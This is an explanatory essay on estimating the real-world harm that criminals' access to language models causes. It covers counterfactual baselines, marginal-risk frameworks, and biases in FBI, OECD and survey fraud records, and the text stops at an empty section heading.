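# Estimating How Much Real-World Harm Language Model Access Causes, from Observational Data

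## What it means for model access to cause harm

Fraudsters, hackers and a few people seeking weapons have used language models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the harm these people do would have happened without the models. Researchers cannot run a randomized experiment to measure how much the models add, because nobody can give chatbots to a random half of criminals and withhold them from the rest. They instead use observational data, such as victims' reports, developers' records of misuse, databases of attacks, and the dates on which access to a model began or ended. They first need to define what they are estimating, because "harm caused by AI" can refer to several quantities, some of which can be many times larger than others.

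Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, told Reuters that a recruiter promised him a job in Bangkok but he ended up in a guarded scam compound on the border of Myanmar and Thailand (published in Insurance Journal as *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, 2025). He said he worked there for four months in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages that drew Americans into fake cryptocurrency investments. Okindo posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer and wrote to US estate agents. When an agent asked about crypto or the local housing market, he pasted the question into ChatGPT and sent back the answer. Reuters could not verify every detail, but his account broadly matched those its reporters had heard from about a dozen other forced labourers.

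A good part of those frauds would probably have happened without the chatbot, and some probably would not have. Much of the operation did not depend on it. The bosses supplied the guards, the computers, a day-by-day script for each week-long scam and a quota of two depositing agents a day, and they beat workers who missed their targets. Another man Reuters interviewed was working as a scammer in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, but he said the chatbot transformed his job because he could court dozens of people at once and they trusted him more. Nobody inside the compound could know what share of the fraud depended on the chatbot.

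### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Model access means the ability of a person or group to use a given language model, whether through a company's service or by running downloaded weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Its marginal contribution is the harm that occurs with that access minus the harm that would have occurred without it. To put this in symbols, let Y be some measure of harm in a stated population over a stated period, such as the money Americans lost to fraud in 2025. Write Y(1) for the value Y takes if offenders and everyone else have access, and Y(0) for the value it takes in the same population and the same year if they do not. Then

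marginal contribution = Y(1) − Y(0).

Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives the general version, in which every unit *i* (a patient, a town, a country) has one outcome Yᵢ(1) under a treatment and another, Yᵢ(0), without it. People had access to chatbots in 2025, so we can observe only Y(1) for that year. Y(0) is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had access been different. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the inability to observe both outcomes for the same unit the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better records do not solve this problem, because even a perfect list of every fraud in 2025, with a note of which ones involved a chatbot, would give Y(1) to the dollar while Y(0) remained unobserved.

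For most purposes, Y has to be a total for a whole population. Defining the effect separately for each fraudster, as a doctor might define a drug's effect on one patient, requires that one person's exposure not change anyone else's outcome. This condition is part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Fraud violates it because two scammers may be after the same victim's savings, and a spam filter built on a language model protects people who have never used a chatbot.

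### Use, success, volume and total harm

Four questions tend to run together in public discussion.

Whether offenders used a model is the easiest question to settle, and developers often do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles, translate messages and forge documents. OpenAI could see the conversations but not the money, and it described the full losses as unknown.

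Two further questions are whether the model helped a given attempt succeed and whether it led to more attempts. Both affect the total harm from fraud, which is roughly the number of people approached, times the share who fall for it, times the average loss. Suppose a team approaches 1,000 people without a chatbot and 1 percent of them pay, which makes 10 victims. With a chatbot, the team approaches 1,500 people and 1.2 percent pay, which makes 18. (These figures are invented, as are those in the examples below.) An experiment on the persuasiveness of the messages would measure only the 20 percent rise in the share who pay, but the number of victims rises by 80 percent. The man who courted dozens of people at once was describing both changes.

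The fourth question is whether total harm rose, which also depends on other people's behaviour. Suppose that offenders in some country used a language model in 100 frauds in one month. They would have committed 80 of these without one, by writing the messages themselves or copying old ones. Suppose also that filters built on language models stopped 5 other frauds, and that another 900 frauds took place that language models did not affect.

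| Frauds in the month | With model access | Without model access |
|---|---|---|
| Committed with a model, or by the same offenders without one | 100 | 80 |
| Stopped by model-based filters when these exist | 0 | 5 |
| Unaffected by models | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 985 |

Suppose a headline accurately reports 100 AI-enabled frauds, meaning frauds in which offenders used models. If offenders' use of models added 20 frauds and defenders' use prevented 5, the gross effect is 20 frauds and the net effect, or marginal contribution, is 15. Treating all 100 frauds as the marginal contribution would overstate it by a factor of almost seven.

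Displacement, where model access changes the method, place or type of harm but not the total, can shrink the figure further. Suppose that people who would have run 12 telephone scams without a chatbot instead committed 12 of the 20 additional frauds. The world without models then has 997 frauds, and the net effect is 3. A researcher who looked only at written scams would still find 15 more of them. Displacement is a realistic concern, since OpenAI reports that its investigators routinely see criminal groups move between types of scam or combine several in one operation.

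The chatbot could also have increased the losses from the 80 frauds that would have happened anyway. If it enabled the offenders to take $12,000 from each victim instead of $10,000, those victims lost an extra $160,000 in total, even though the number of frauds did not change. A study that counts incidents would miss this, so researchers have to state the unit of harm when they report a result.

Counts of use by defenders deserve the same scepticism as counts of use by offenders. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. This is the company's own estimate, and it compares numbers of uses rather than harm prevented and caused. If someone pastes in a suspicious text message that they were about to delete, ChatGPT hasn't prevented a loss. To turn the ratio into a net effect, a researcher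 would need to know how many of those people would have paid the scammers without ChatGPT, which is again the missing Y(0), this time for the victims.

### Choosing the baseline

So far, "without access" has meant a world with no language models. Other baselines are possible, and how much harm access causes depends on which one we use. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, which causes lung cancer compared with not smoking but prevents it compared with smoking two packs. "The effect of smoking a pack a day" therefore has no meaning until we specify the alternative.

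Suppose a country would lose $10 billion a year to fraud with no language models, $12 billion with last year's models, and $12.9 billion with the models that a developer's rivals offer today. The developer releases a new model, and losses rise to $13 billion. The increase is $1 billion compared with last year's models, $0.1 billion compared with the rivals' current models, and $3 billion compared with no language models, though all the models together caused that $3 billion increase. All three figures are correct. A legislature that wants to know whether language models have made fraud worse needs the $3 billion figure. A developer that wants to know what its own release would change, given that its rivals' models are already available, has reason to use the $0.1 billion figure.

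The choice of baseline often goes unstated. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers variously compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

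### The marginal risk framework

The current use of "marginal risk" in AI policy goes back largely to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). They wrote it when governments were considering restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. They objected that people pointed to things an open model could do, such as give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, without checking whether a web search could do the same. Marginal risk, as they define it, is the additional risk to society from open models compared with closed models, older technology or some other reference point. It concerns harm that might happen, while the marginal contribution defined above concerns harm over a stated period, but both involve the same subtraction.

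"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" adapts threat modelling from computer security into six steps. An analyst should identify the threat and who would carry it out, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe existing defences, give evidence of the risk open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state uncertainties and assumptions. The paper assesses seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and rates six of the analyses incomplete.

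A 2023 study of spear phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its recipient) gave examples of successful scams, but it didn't estimate how much damage such scams already did and included little on how well email filters stop them. A study of disinformation showed that models cut the cost of writing propaganda. It left out the cost of distributing it, keeping up fake profiles and staying ahead of moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought likely to exceed the cost of writing. A discussion of malware contained no comparison with what attackers could find online or get from closed models. Each analysis lacks some part of Y(0), or of the path from a cheaper input to a completed harm. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot establish an increase in risk by itself.

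The framework's creators applied its six steps and got different answers for different harms. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and the tools needed little skill. Both judgements date from February 2024, and the first rested on an explicit assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The creators acknowledge that the framework has no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit and covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. It is also a checklist for arguments, so a researcher who completes all six steps still needs a way to estimate the marginal risk in the fourth.

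The US government took up the idea within months. The NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, built its 2024 report on open model weights around marginal risks and benefits. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. The baseline set by the third condition matters because it excludes all the effects of earlier releases.

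### When every step is small

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They point out that if developers generally adopt the post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe compared with its predecessors while the total danger rises to an unacceptable level. Their example of a pre-AI baseline is the technology of 2023, which already included ChatGPT, so even that comparison would leave out whatever the first chatbots added to the danger.

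The increases from successive model releases compound. If there are 1,000 frauds a month and each new model adds 3 percent to the number that would occur with the models already out, there will be about 1,426 a month after twelve releases. Each of the twelve developers can truthfully report an increase of 3 percent, even though fraud has risen by 43 percent in total. If they had released the same improvements in twice as many steps, each reported increase would have been about half as large.

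The problem is starker when models are substitutes. Suppose two models are equally useful to fraudsters, and either one alone would lead to 200 more frauds. Removing one changes nothing, because the fraudsters use the other. Each model's marginal contribution, given the other, is therefore zero, even though the two together account for 200 frauds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a parallel from asbestos litigation. A miner works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each employer can argue that he would have fallen ill without its mine, but some courts still hold every employer liable.

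Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen developers with published safety frameworks referred in them, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Critics object that this reasoning excuses a gradual rise in risk, because no single step looks large enough to refuse and the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies also take into account the models they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

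The claim that one more model changes nothing is also a factual claim that can be false. According to Williams and colleagues, it holds for misuse only if offenders know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. For example, a fraudster who has only heard of ChatGPT gets no help from an obscure model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues also doubt that offenders usually gain nothing from using both models.

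A good reply to the broader objection is that the same subtraction can cover all language models together instead of one at a time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without any use of language models, from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. A marginal figure calculated this way shows the slow accumulation that the critics fear. Their objection still applies to a particular baseline, and to the inference that a small addition is acceptable. The NTIA itself rejected that inference, saying that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

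The last full year without ChatGPT was 2021, and a world without language models becomes harder to reconstruct each year. Comparing this month's model with last month's is easier but gives a legislature less information.

### Why tests of models are not enough

Developers and safety institutes test what models can do. These tests can show that a model can write a convincing phishing message or find a flaw in a program, but not how many offenders will use it this way, what they would have used otherwise, or how banks and email providers will respond. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticize safety policies that treat capability as a stand-in for risk, because this often neglects the threat landscape outside the model. Most current evaluations also still fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

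Trials with human subjects come closer, since researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results. But these trials measure success under trial conditions. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested nine chatbot-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. About 11 percent clicked, and no money was at stake. Estimating national losses from that result would also require data that a volunteer study doesn't provide, including the number of attempts, how many get past filters, the share of clicks that end in a payment, and the scams that these ones replaced.

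Observational data come from real offenders, victims and defences, so the totals already include displacement and counter-measures, at least to the extent that victims report what happened to them. But the data lack Y(0). *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that researchers in epidemiology use a substitute for the outcome they cannot see, and that the answer is right only if the substitute would have had the same outcome as the missing one. In studies of language models, possible substitutes include the same country before ChatGPT, a type of crime that chatbots do little to help, and users who lost access when a government banned a service. Each of these may fail to match for different reasons.

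## How harms are recorded, and how reporting distorts the count

To compare harm with and without model access, researchers need to count harm in at least two periods or groups, but nobody observes all of it. A fraud enters a dataset only if a victim notices and reports it and someone files it under the right heading, and some cases are lost at each of these steps.

### From a fraud to a row in a dataset

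Suppose an estate agent who heard from Duncan Okindo put $5,000 into the fake cryptocurrency platform. She might not notice the theft for weeks. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), such platforms show victims fake profits, and the scammers demand taxes and fees when a victim tries to withdraw money. Once she notices, she can tell her bank, the local police, the FBI or nobody. The FBI says shame and fear often stop victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) from reporting it, and embarrassment probably has a similar effect on a professional who took a stranger's investment tip.

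Each complaint to IC3 can have only one crime type. A fraud that began as a flirtation and ended on a fake trading site therefore counts as romance fraud or investment fraud, but not both. Some complaints seem to have no type, since the 26 types in the report add up to 768,452 of the 1,008,597 complaints for 2025.

The last step is the AI label, which IC3 uses when a complaint refers to artificial intelligence. The agent thought she was writing to a Texas cattle rancher, so she has no reason to mention ChatGPT. Her $5,000 enters the data as ordinary investment fraud, even though a chatbot wrote some of the messages.

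### How a record can rise when crime does not

Let N be the true number of incidents of some kind in a year. The reporting rate, r, is the share of them that enters a given record, and the labelling rate, l, is the share of those that get the right label. Then

recorded count = N × r × l.

We can leave out l when counting all frauds, whatever the method. If 10,000 frauds take place every year and 10 percent are reported, the record contains 1,000. If the reporting rate rises to 12 percent the next year, recorded frauds rise by 20 percent, to 1,200, even though the actual number of frauds hasn't changed.

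Brame, Turner and Paternoster (2012), in *Surveying Residential Burglaries*, point out that the share of US household burglaries that victims reported to the police fell from 59 percent in 2010 to 52 percent in 2011. That drop alone would cut the police count by about 12 percent, even if the number of burglaries stayed the same. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the police count of residential burglaries fell by 13 percent that year. The city's police chief attributed a 7.1 percent fall in overall crime largely to officers closely watching potential criminals. Brame and colleagues objected that the year-on-year comparison depended on an untestable assumption that victims' reporting had stayed the same.

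A comparison group does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose a researcher compares the change in investment scams, which chatbots might help, with the change in thefts of cheques from the post, which they should not. Write R for the recorded count and Δ for the change from one year to the next. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so for each crime

Δ ln R = Δ ln N + Δ ln r.

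Subtracting the equation for cheques (C) from the equation for scams (S) gives

Δ ln R_S − Δ ln R_C = (Δ ln N_S − Δ ln N_C) + (Δ ln r_S − Δ ln r_C).

The researcher can calculate the left side but wants to know the first bracket. The second bracket is the bias, which equals the difference between the two groups' changes in log reporting rate. If the reporting rate for scams rises from 10 to 12 percent while the rate for cheque theft rises from 10 to 11 percent, the bias is ln 1.2 − ln 1.1, or about 0.087. The researcher would find that scams had risen 9 percent relative to cheque theft even though neither crime had changed. If a count depends on a label, the bias also includes the difference between the two groups' changes in log labelling rate.

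Reporting rates can bias a comparison of proportional changes in two crimes only if the rates themselves change. If victims report 5 percent of scams and 50 percent of stolen cheques every year, the comparison is unbiased. A comparison of raw counts would still be biased, because if both crimes rise by 1,000 incidents, recorded scams rise by 50 and recorded cheque thefts by 500.

Access to language models can itself change reporting rates. News stories about AI scams may prompt victims to recognize what happened to them and complain. People also ask chatbots whether a message is a scam, and a chatbot can help them write the complaint. But scams that a model makes more convincing may go unnoticed for longer. Brame and colleagues saw no basis for treating reporting errors in crime data as random. The same caution applies here, because errors that change with model access do not average out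 in a larger dataset.

### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

The best-known official figure on AI and crime comes from IC3. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. For the first time, it also counted complaints that referred to AI. There were 22,364 of these (2.2 percent of all complaints), with losses of about $893 million (4.3 percent of all losses).

| Crime type | All complaints | Complaints that refer to AI | Share | Losses in AI complaints |
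|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |

A complaint in the AI column shows that somebody mentioned AI when describing a crime. The offender may not have used a language model, because the FBI also counts cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities as AI. The crime might also have happened anyway.

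The count probably misses many cases. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a wire transfer. The FBI warns that chatbots can quickly write official-sounding emails for this purpose, yet only 135 of 24,768 such complaints refer to AI. Victims can sometimes spot a fake video, but they can't tell whether a chatbot or a person wrote a well-written email. The shares in the table are lowest for the two crimes that depend most on written messages, as we would expect if victims mention only the AI they can see. But the shares would also be low if few of these criminals used AI, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations from the label alone.

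The FBI reports that investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion in total, compared with $632 million in complaints that refer to AI. This gap doesn't show that victims failed to recognize AI, because it would be just as large if offenders had used no AI in the remaining cases. The FBI overstates the evidence when it describes the gap as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved, though that may well be true.

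The count also includes complaints that it shouldn't. A fraudster who sells shares in an imaginary AI trading program will generate complaints that refer to AI even if he wrote every word himself. Other victims may guess that a fluent stranger was a chatbot. Because AI complaints are a small part of a very large total, even a low error rate among the other complaints can greatly inflate the AI count. If 1 percent of all the other complaints mentioned AI wrongly, they would make up almost 10,000 of the 22,364.

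No trend is available yet, because IC3 did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so the counts for those years are missing, not zero. The 2026 figure will not establish a trend either, because by then victims will have heard more about AI scams and the analysts who classify complaints will have had a year's practice with the label. The count could double only because a larger share of cases gets labelled.

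Changes in reporting can also distort IC3's older series. Total complaints rose by 17 percent in 2025, from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. A rise in the reporting rate from 10 to 11.7 percent would be enough to produce this increase, even if crime stayed the same. Among people aged 60 and over, phishing complaints rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. I doubt that a change in crime alone explains a seventeenfold rise in two years, and I would suspect a change in classification or in who files complaints before I suspected chatbots.

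### Counts that follow news, customers and detectors

Incident monitors try to count AI harms worldwide, and most depend on news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service groups articles about the same event, and the monitor takes in about 1,000 events a day that are tagged as AI-related. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it could have. Another model writes the summaries and merges duplicates.

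The OECD's record includes only harms that journalists cover, and the OECD accepts that it probably captures only a subset. The record may also count a harm twice if coverage lasts for weeks, because the system tends to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a new event. The OECD replaced its older classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier events since. Joining an archived copy of the old series to the new one will therefore produce a break caused by the change in method rather than a change in harm.

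Entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* vary widely in what they represent. *Generative AI Drives Surge in Cybercrime Effectiveness and Volume* covers a speech at a summit in India, in which the head of a security non-profit warned about AI-enabled scams. *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* covers a study of spam by two universities and Barracuda, a security company. A third entry covers a gang in Lucknow that used ChatGPT to help forge cricket tickets. The monitor classes all three as AI incidents. Another entry concerns a retired woman in Antalya who lost 700,000 Turkish lira to scammers. The monitor gives it the same label because an "AI-supported system" promised her gains, which could mean that the scammers used AI or only that they claimed to.

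Monthly counts in the OECD's monitor reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. But the OECD (2026) reported in a January conference talk that incidents had stayed stable as a share of all AI news events. Dividing by AI news is a reasonable first correction for media attention. It does not recover the true count, because AI news also grows with product launches and lawsuits, and the share would stay flat if harm and AI news both doubled.

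The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, uses human editors rather than programs, but its count depends on where they look. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 entries added between February and April 2026, when Atherton was searching news sources in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. At least nine of the 22 entries on scams with fake media came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of those nine concerned videos from 2023 or 2024. A researcher who used the date of entry would wrongly find a surge in Balkan scams in early 2026. Laws that require developers to report incidents will fill few of the gaps because the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious cases, as TIME noted in January 2026.

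Security companies count attacks on their own customers. A company that doubles its customers will block roughly twice as many attacks, and winning a contract with a large bank will also change the mix of attacks it records. Security companies also sell protection, so they have more reason to publish an alarming figure than an unremarkable one. Counts from public reporting sites, such as AbuseIPDB for abusive internet addresses and Chainabuse for cryptocurrency scams, also depend on who chooses to contribute.

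AI companies can see an offender's conversation with the model, which victims can't. But their disclosures cover only the users they detect on their own services, so a count of banned accounts leaves out anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. A company that improves its detection will also report more misuse. If 10,000 accounts misuse a service every year and the company's detection rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, its count rises from 2,000 to 3,000. Public records of software vulnerabilities can likewise grow because defenders search harder.

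Even rewording a rule can change how many offences are recorded. In April 2025 the British government clarified that a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery of business property. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, reported in October 2026 that recorded robberies of business property in England and Wales had risen by 67 percent in a year, partly because of the clarification. Robberies of personal property fell by 7 percent.

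### Surveys and bank records

One remedy is to ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims, so that the count doesn't depend on who decides to report. The Crime Survey for England and Wales does this through face-to-face interviews. It estimated 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, up 11 percent from 4.1 million a year earlier, so some of the growth in fraud is real. An earlier ONS release showed a steeper rise, from 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 to 4.2 million in the year to March 2025.

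The survey also allows a rough check on the official record. In the year to June 2026, victims made 348,944 reports directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, equal to about 8 percent of the survey's total. These reports rose by 15 percent, while the survey's estimate of fraud rose by 11 percent. The reporting rate therefore rose by roughly 4 percent (1.15/1.11 ≈ 1.04), and growth in fraud accounts for most of the increase in reports. The ONS attributes some of the increase to improvements in the reporting system. Reports from UK Finance, a banking trade body, rose by 79 percent over the same period, which the ONS attributes mainly to closer engagement with UK Finance's members. A researcher who had only the UK Finance series might have greatly overestimated the growth in fraud.

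This calculation assumes that the survey and the record cover the same crimes, which they do only approximately. The survey leaves out businesses, tourists and people in care homes or student halls. It also misses fraud that victims have not noticed or do not want to discuss with an interviewer. Its categories do not distinguish fraud that involved AI, and victims could not reliably identify it if asked.

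The survey's annual figure also cannot be used to date a change to the month of a model's release, because it mixes nearly two years of events. The interviews behind the latest estimate covered crimes from July 2024 to May 2026. The pandemic stopped face-to-face interviews, so there are no comparable estimates for the years ending March 2021 and March 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared.

Researchers can also use a survey to estimate who reports crimes, then adjust the police data for each type of victim and offence. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) does this for violent crime in the United States. The adjustment depends on an accurate model of who reports, and the study's own checks showed that its model did not fit the police data properly. The paper also warns that victims forget events, give untrue answers and sometimes describe an incident differently from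 the police.

Bank loss data do not depend on victims' memory. A bank that refunds a customer has to record the payment, even if the customer never contacts the police. In the survey for the year to March 2025, about 3 million frauds involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of them. To read a trend from bank data, we have to assume that the same banks contribute each year, that they define fraud the same way, and that refund rules do not change, because the prospect of a refund gives victims a reason to come forward. Cifas, a British non-profit, logged over 220,000 cases in its fraud database in the first half of 2026, a record for that half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). The ONS cautions that changes in membership can affect comparisons over time in such data.

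Bank data also cover some scams much better than others. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for about $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI counted. In those cases, the victim's bank may have recorded only an ordinary transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange.

### Overlap between lists

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the number of cases missing from every list by looking at how far two lists overlap. Suppose that in one year the police have a list of 400 frauds in a city, the banks have a list of 600, and 120 frauds are on both. The banks therefore caught 120 of the 400 frauds known to the police, or 30 percent. If they also caught 30 percent of all frauds, the total is 600 ÷ 0.3 = 2,000. In general,

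estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap.

The two lists contain 880 different frauds between them, so the estimate implies that another 1,120 appear on neither.

This works only if being on one list does not make a fraud more likely to be on the other. If banks tell their customers to call the police, the overlap grows. An overlap of 240 instead of 120 would halve the estimate to 1,000, even if the true total were 2,000. Large losses also increase the overlap, because victims are more likely to report them to both the bank and the police. Missed matches raise the estimate. If half of the 120 matches were missed because names were spelled differently, the estimate would double to 4,000. Both lists must also cover the same place and period, and frauds that nobody notices cannot appear on either.

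The existing lists do not fit these conditions well. Cifas and UK Finance pass their cases to Report Fraud, so a case that appears on two lists may show only that one organization forwarded it to the other. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both draw heavily on the news, so a large overlap between them could result from using the same articles rather than from capturing most of the harm.

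### Outcomes that models should not affect

Another approach uses a crime that language models should not affect but that victims report through the same channel as scams. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. If the true number of stolen cheques is steady and the recorded number rises by 10 percent, the reporting rate has probably risen by 10 percent. Dividing the later count of recorded scams by 1.1 then removes the change in reporting, if that change was the same for both crimes.

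Good controls are hard to find. Among people aged 60 and over, investment complaints to IC3 rose by 79 percent in 2025, while complaints about card and cheque fraud rose by 61 percent and those about goods or payments that never arrived rose by 27 percent. The rise in investment complaints shrinks to 11 percent if we use card and cheque fraud as the control, and to 41 percent if we use undelivered goods and payments. Neither control is independent of model use, since chatbots can help thieves trick people out of card details or write listings for goods that do not exist. If models have increased the complaints used as a control, the comparison will hide part of their effect on investment fraud.

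When cheque theft is the control for online scams, thieves who switch from stealing cheques to running scams make the apparent effect on scams too large, because the control falls as scams rise. News coverage can also distort the comparison, because a month of stories about AI scams may lead more victims to report scams without affecting reports of stolen cheques.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

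When none of these corrections is convincing, a researcher can state how far the reporting rate might have moved and give the resulting range of estimates. In the record that rose from 1,000 frauds to 1,200, if the reporting rate could have been anywhere from 10 to 12 percent in either year, the true number was between 8,333 and 10,000 in the first year and between 10,000 and 12,000 in the second. Fraud may have been flat or may have risen by as much as 44 percent. To show that it rose, the researcher would need evidence that the reporting rate increased by less than 20 percent.

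Brame and colleagues used this approach for burglary, combining police counts with the range of reporting rates that a national survey supported. Applying those national rates to Charlotte gives about 11,700 to 13,400 residential burglaries in 2010 and about 11,500 to 13,200 in 2011. The police count fell by 13 percent, but the two ranges are almost the same, so burglary could have gone up. Even these ranges assume that people in Charlotte report burglaries at the national rate. For regressions that use police data, *Exploring the Impact of Measurement Error in Police Recorded Crime Rates* (Pina Sanchez, Brunton-Smith and Buil-Gil, 2023) provides software that shows how the results change under different assumptions about the error.

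The bounds are much wider for AI-related crime because they must also allow for errors in labeling complaints as AI-related. Suppose, for illustration, that between a quarter and all of the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints really involved AI, and that victims mentioned AI in between 5 and 50 percent of the AI-enabled crimes they reported. The number of AI-enabled crimes among IC3's complaints would then be between about 11,000 and 447,000. Better data on victims would narrow this range only slowly, since most of the uncertainty is about what offenders did that their victims couldn't see.

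## How often offenders use models, and how much harm that implies

Victims can seldom report whether an offender used a language model, so researchers have looked for evidence in malicious emails, conversations on criminal forums and the accounts that AI companies ban. They can usually calculate only a share, such as the percentage of scam emails that a model wrote. To estimate harm from that share, they also need to know how much more often an attempt succeeds with a model than without one. So far, that number comes from trials on volunteers and university staff.

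### Emails that a model probably wrote

One entry in the OECD's incident monitor concerned a study of spam that was also the first large measurement of criminals' use of models. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Detectors of model-written text sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss a model's, and nobody had a collection of real criminal emails labelled by whether a person or a model wrote them. The researchers partly solved this problem by using emails from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Criminals almost certainly did not write those with language models, so a detector that flags one has made a mistake. To see how many model-written emails the detectors would miss, the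 team generated some and tested the detectors on them.

The general logic of such a correction is simple. Let f be the share of human-written emails that a detector wrongly flags, and h the share of model-written emails that it rightly flags. If a share m of all emails is model-written, then

flagged share = m × h + (1 − m) × f, so m = (flagged share − f) / (h − f).

Suppose a detector flags 2 percent of the emails from before ChatGPT, catches 80 percent of model-written ones, and flags 15 percent of this month's emails. The model-written share of this month's emails is then (0.15 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 17 percent.

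Hao and colleagues ran three detectors, and all three showed a steady rise in model-written messages after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, they estimated that models wrote at least 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of the business email compromise messages in their data by April 2025, figures they intended as conservative. But they measured the false-positive rate on emails from 2022, so it doesn't account for later changes in how people write. People may write differently now, partly because they read so much chatbot prose. If f had risen to 5 percent in the example above, the true share would be 13 percent instead of 17.

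The spammers seem to have used models mostly for editing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that the model-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but did not differ significantly in urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that spammers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. Because the 51 percent figure is a share of emails, a spammer who sends 10,000 variants of one message counts 10,000 times, and the share of spammers who use models could be far below half. An email that a person drafted and a chatbot edited may also count the same as one that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

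The data also contain only emails that Barracuda detected, while the emails that do harm are mostly those that get through. Suppose a filter stops 95 percent of human-written attacks and 90 percent of model-written ones. If 14 percent of the attacks it stops are model-written, then about 26 percent of the attacks that reach an inbox are model-written.

Even so, the estimate is a useful check on the FBI's figures. Victims mentioned AI in only 0.5 percent of their complaints about business email compromise in 2025. If models wrote the emails in 14 percent of these attacks, and those emails worked no better than others, then victims mentioned AI in only about 4 percent of complaints about model-written emails. The 4 percent is rough because the two datasets cover different victims and slightly different periods, but it supports the suspicion that the FBI's label misses most written uses of AI.

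### What criminals tell one another

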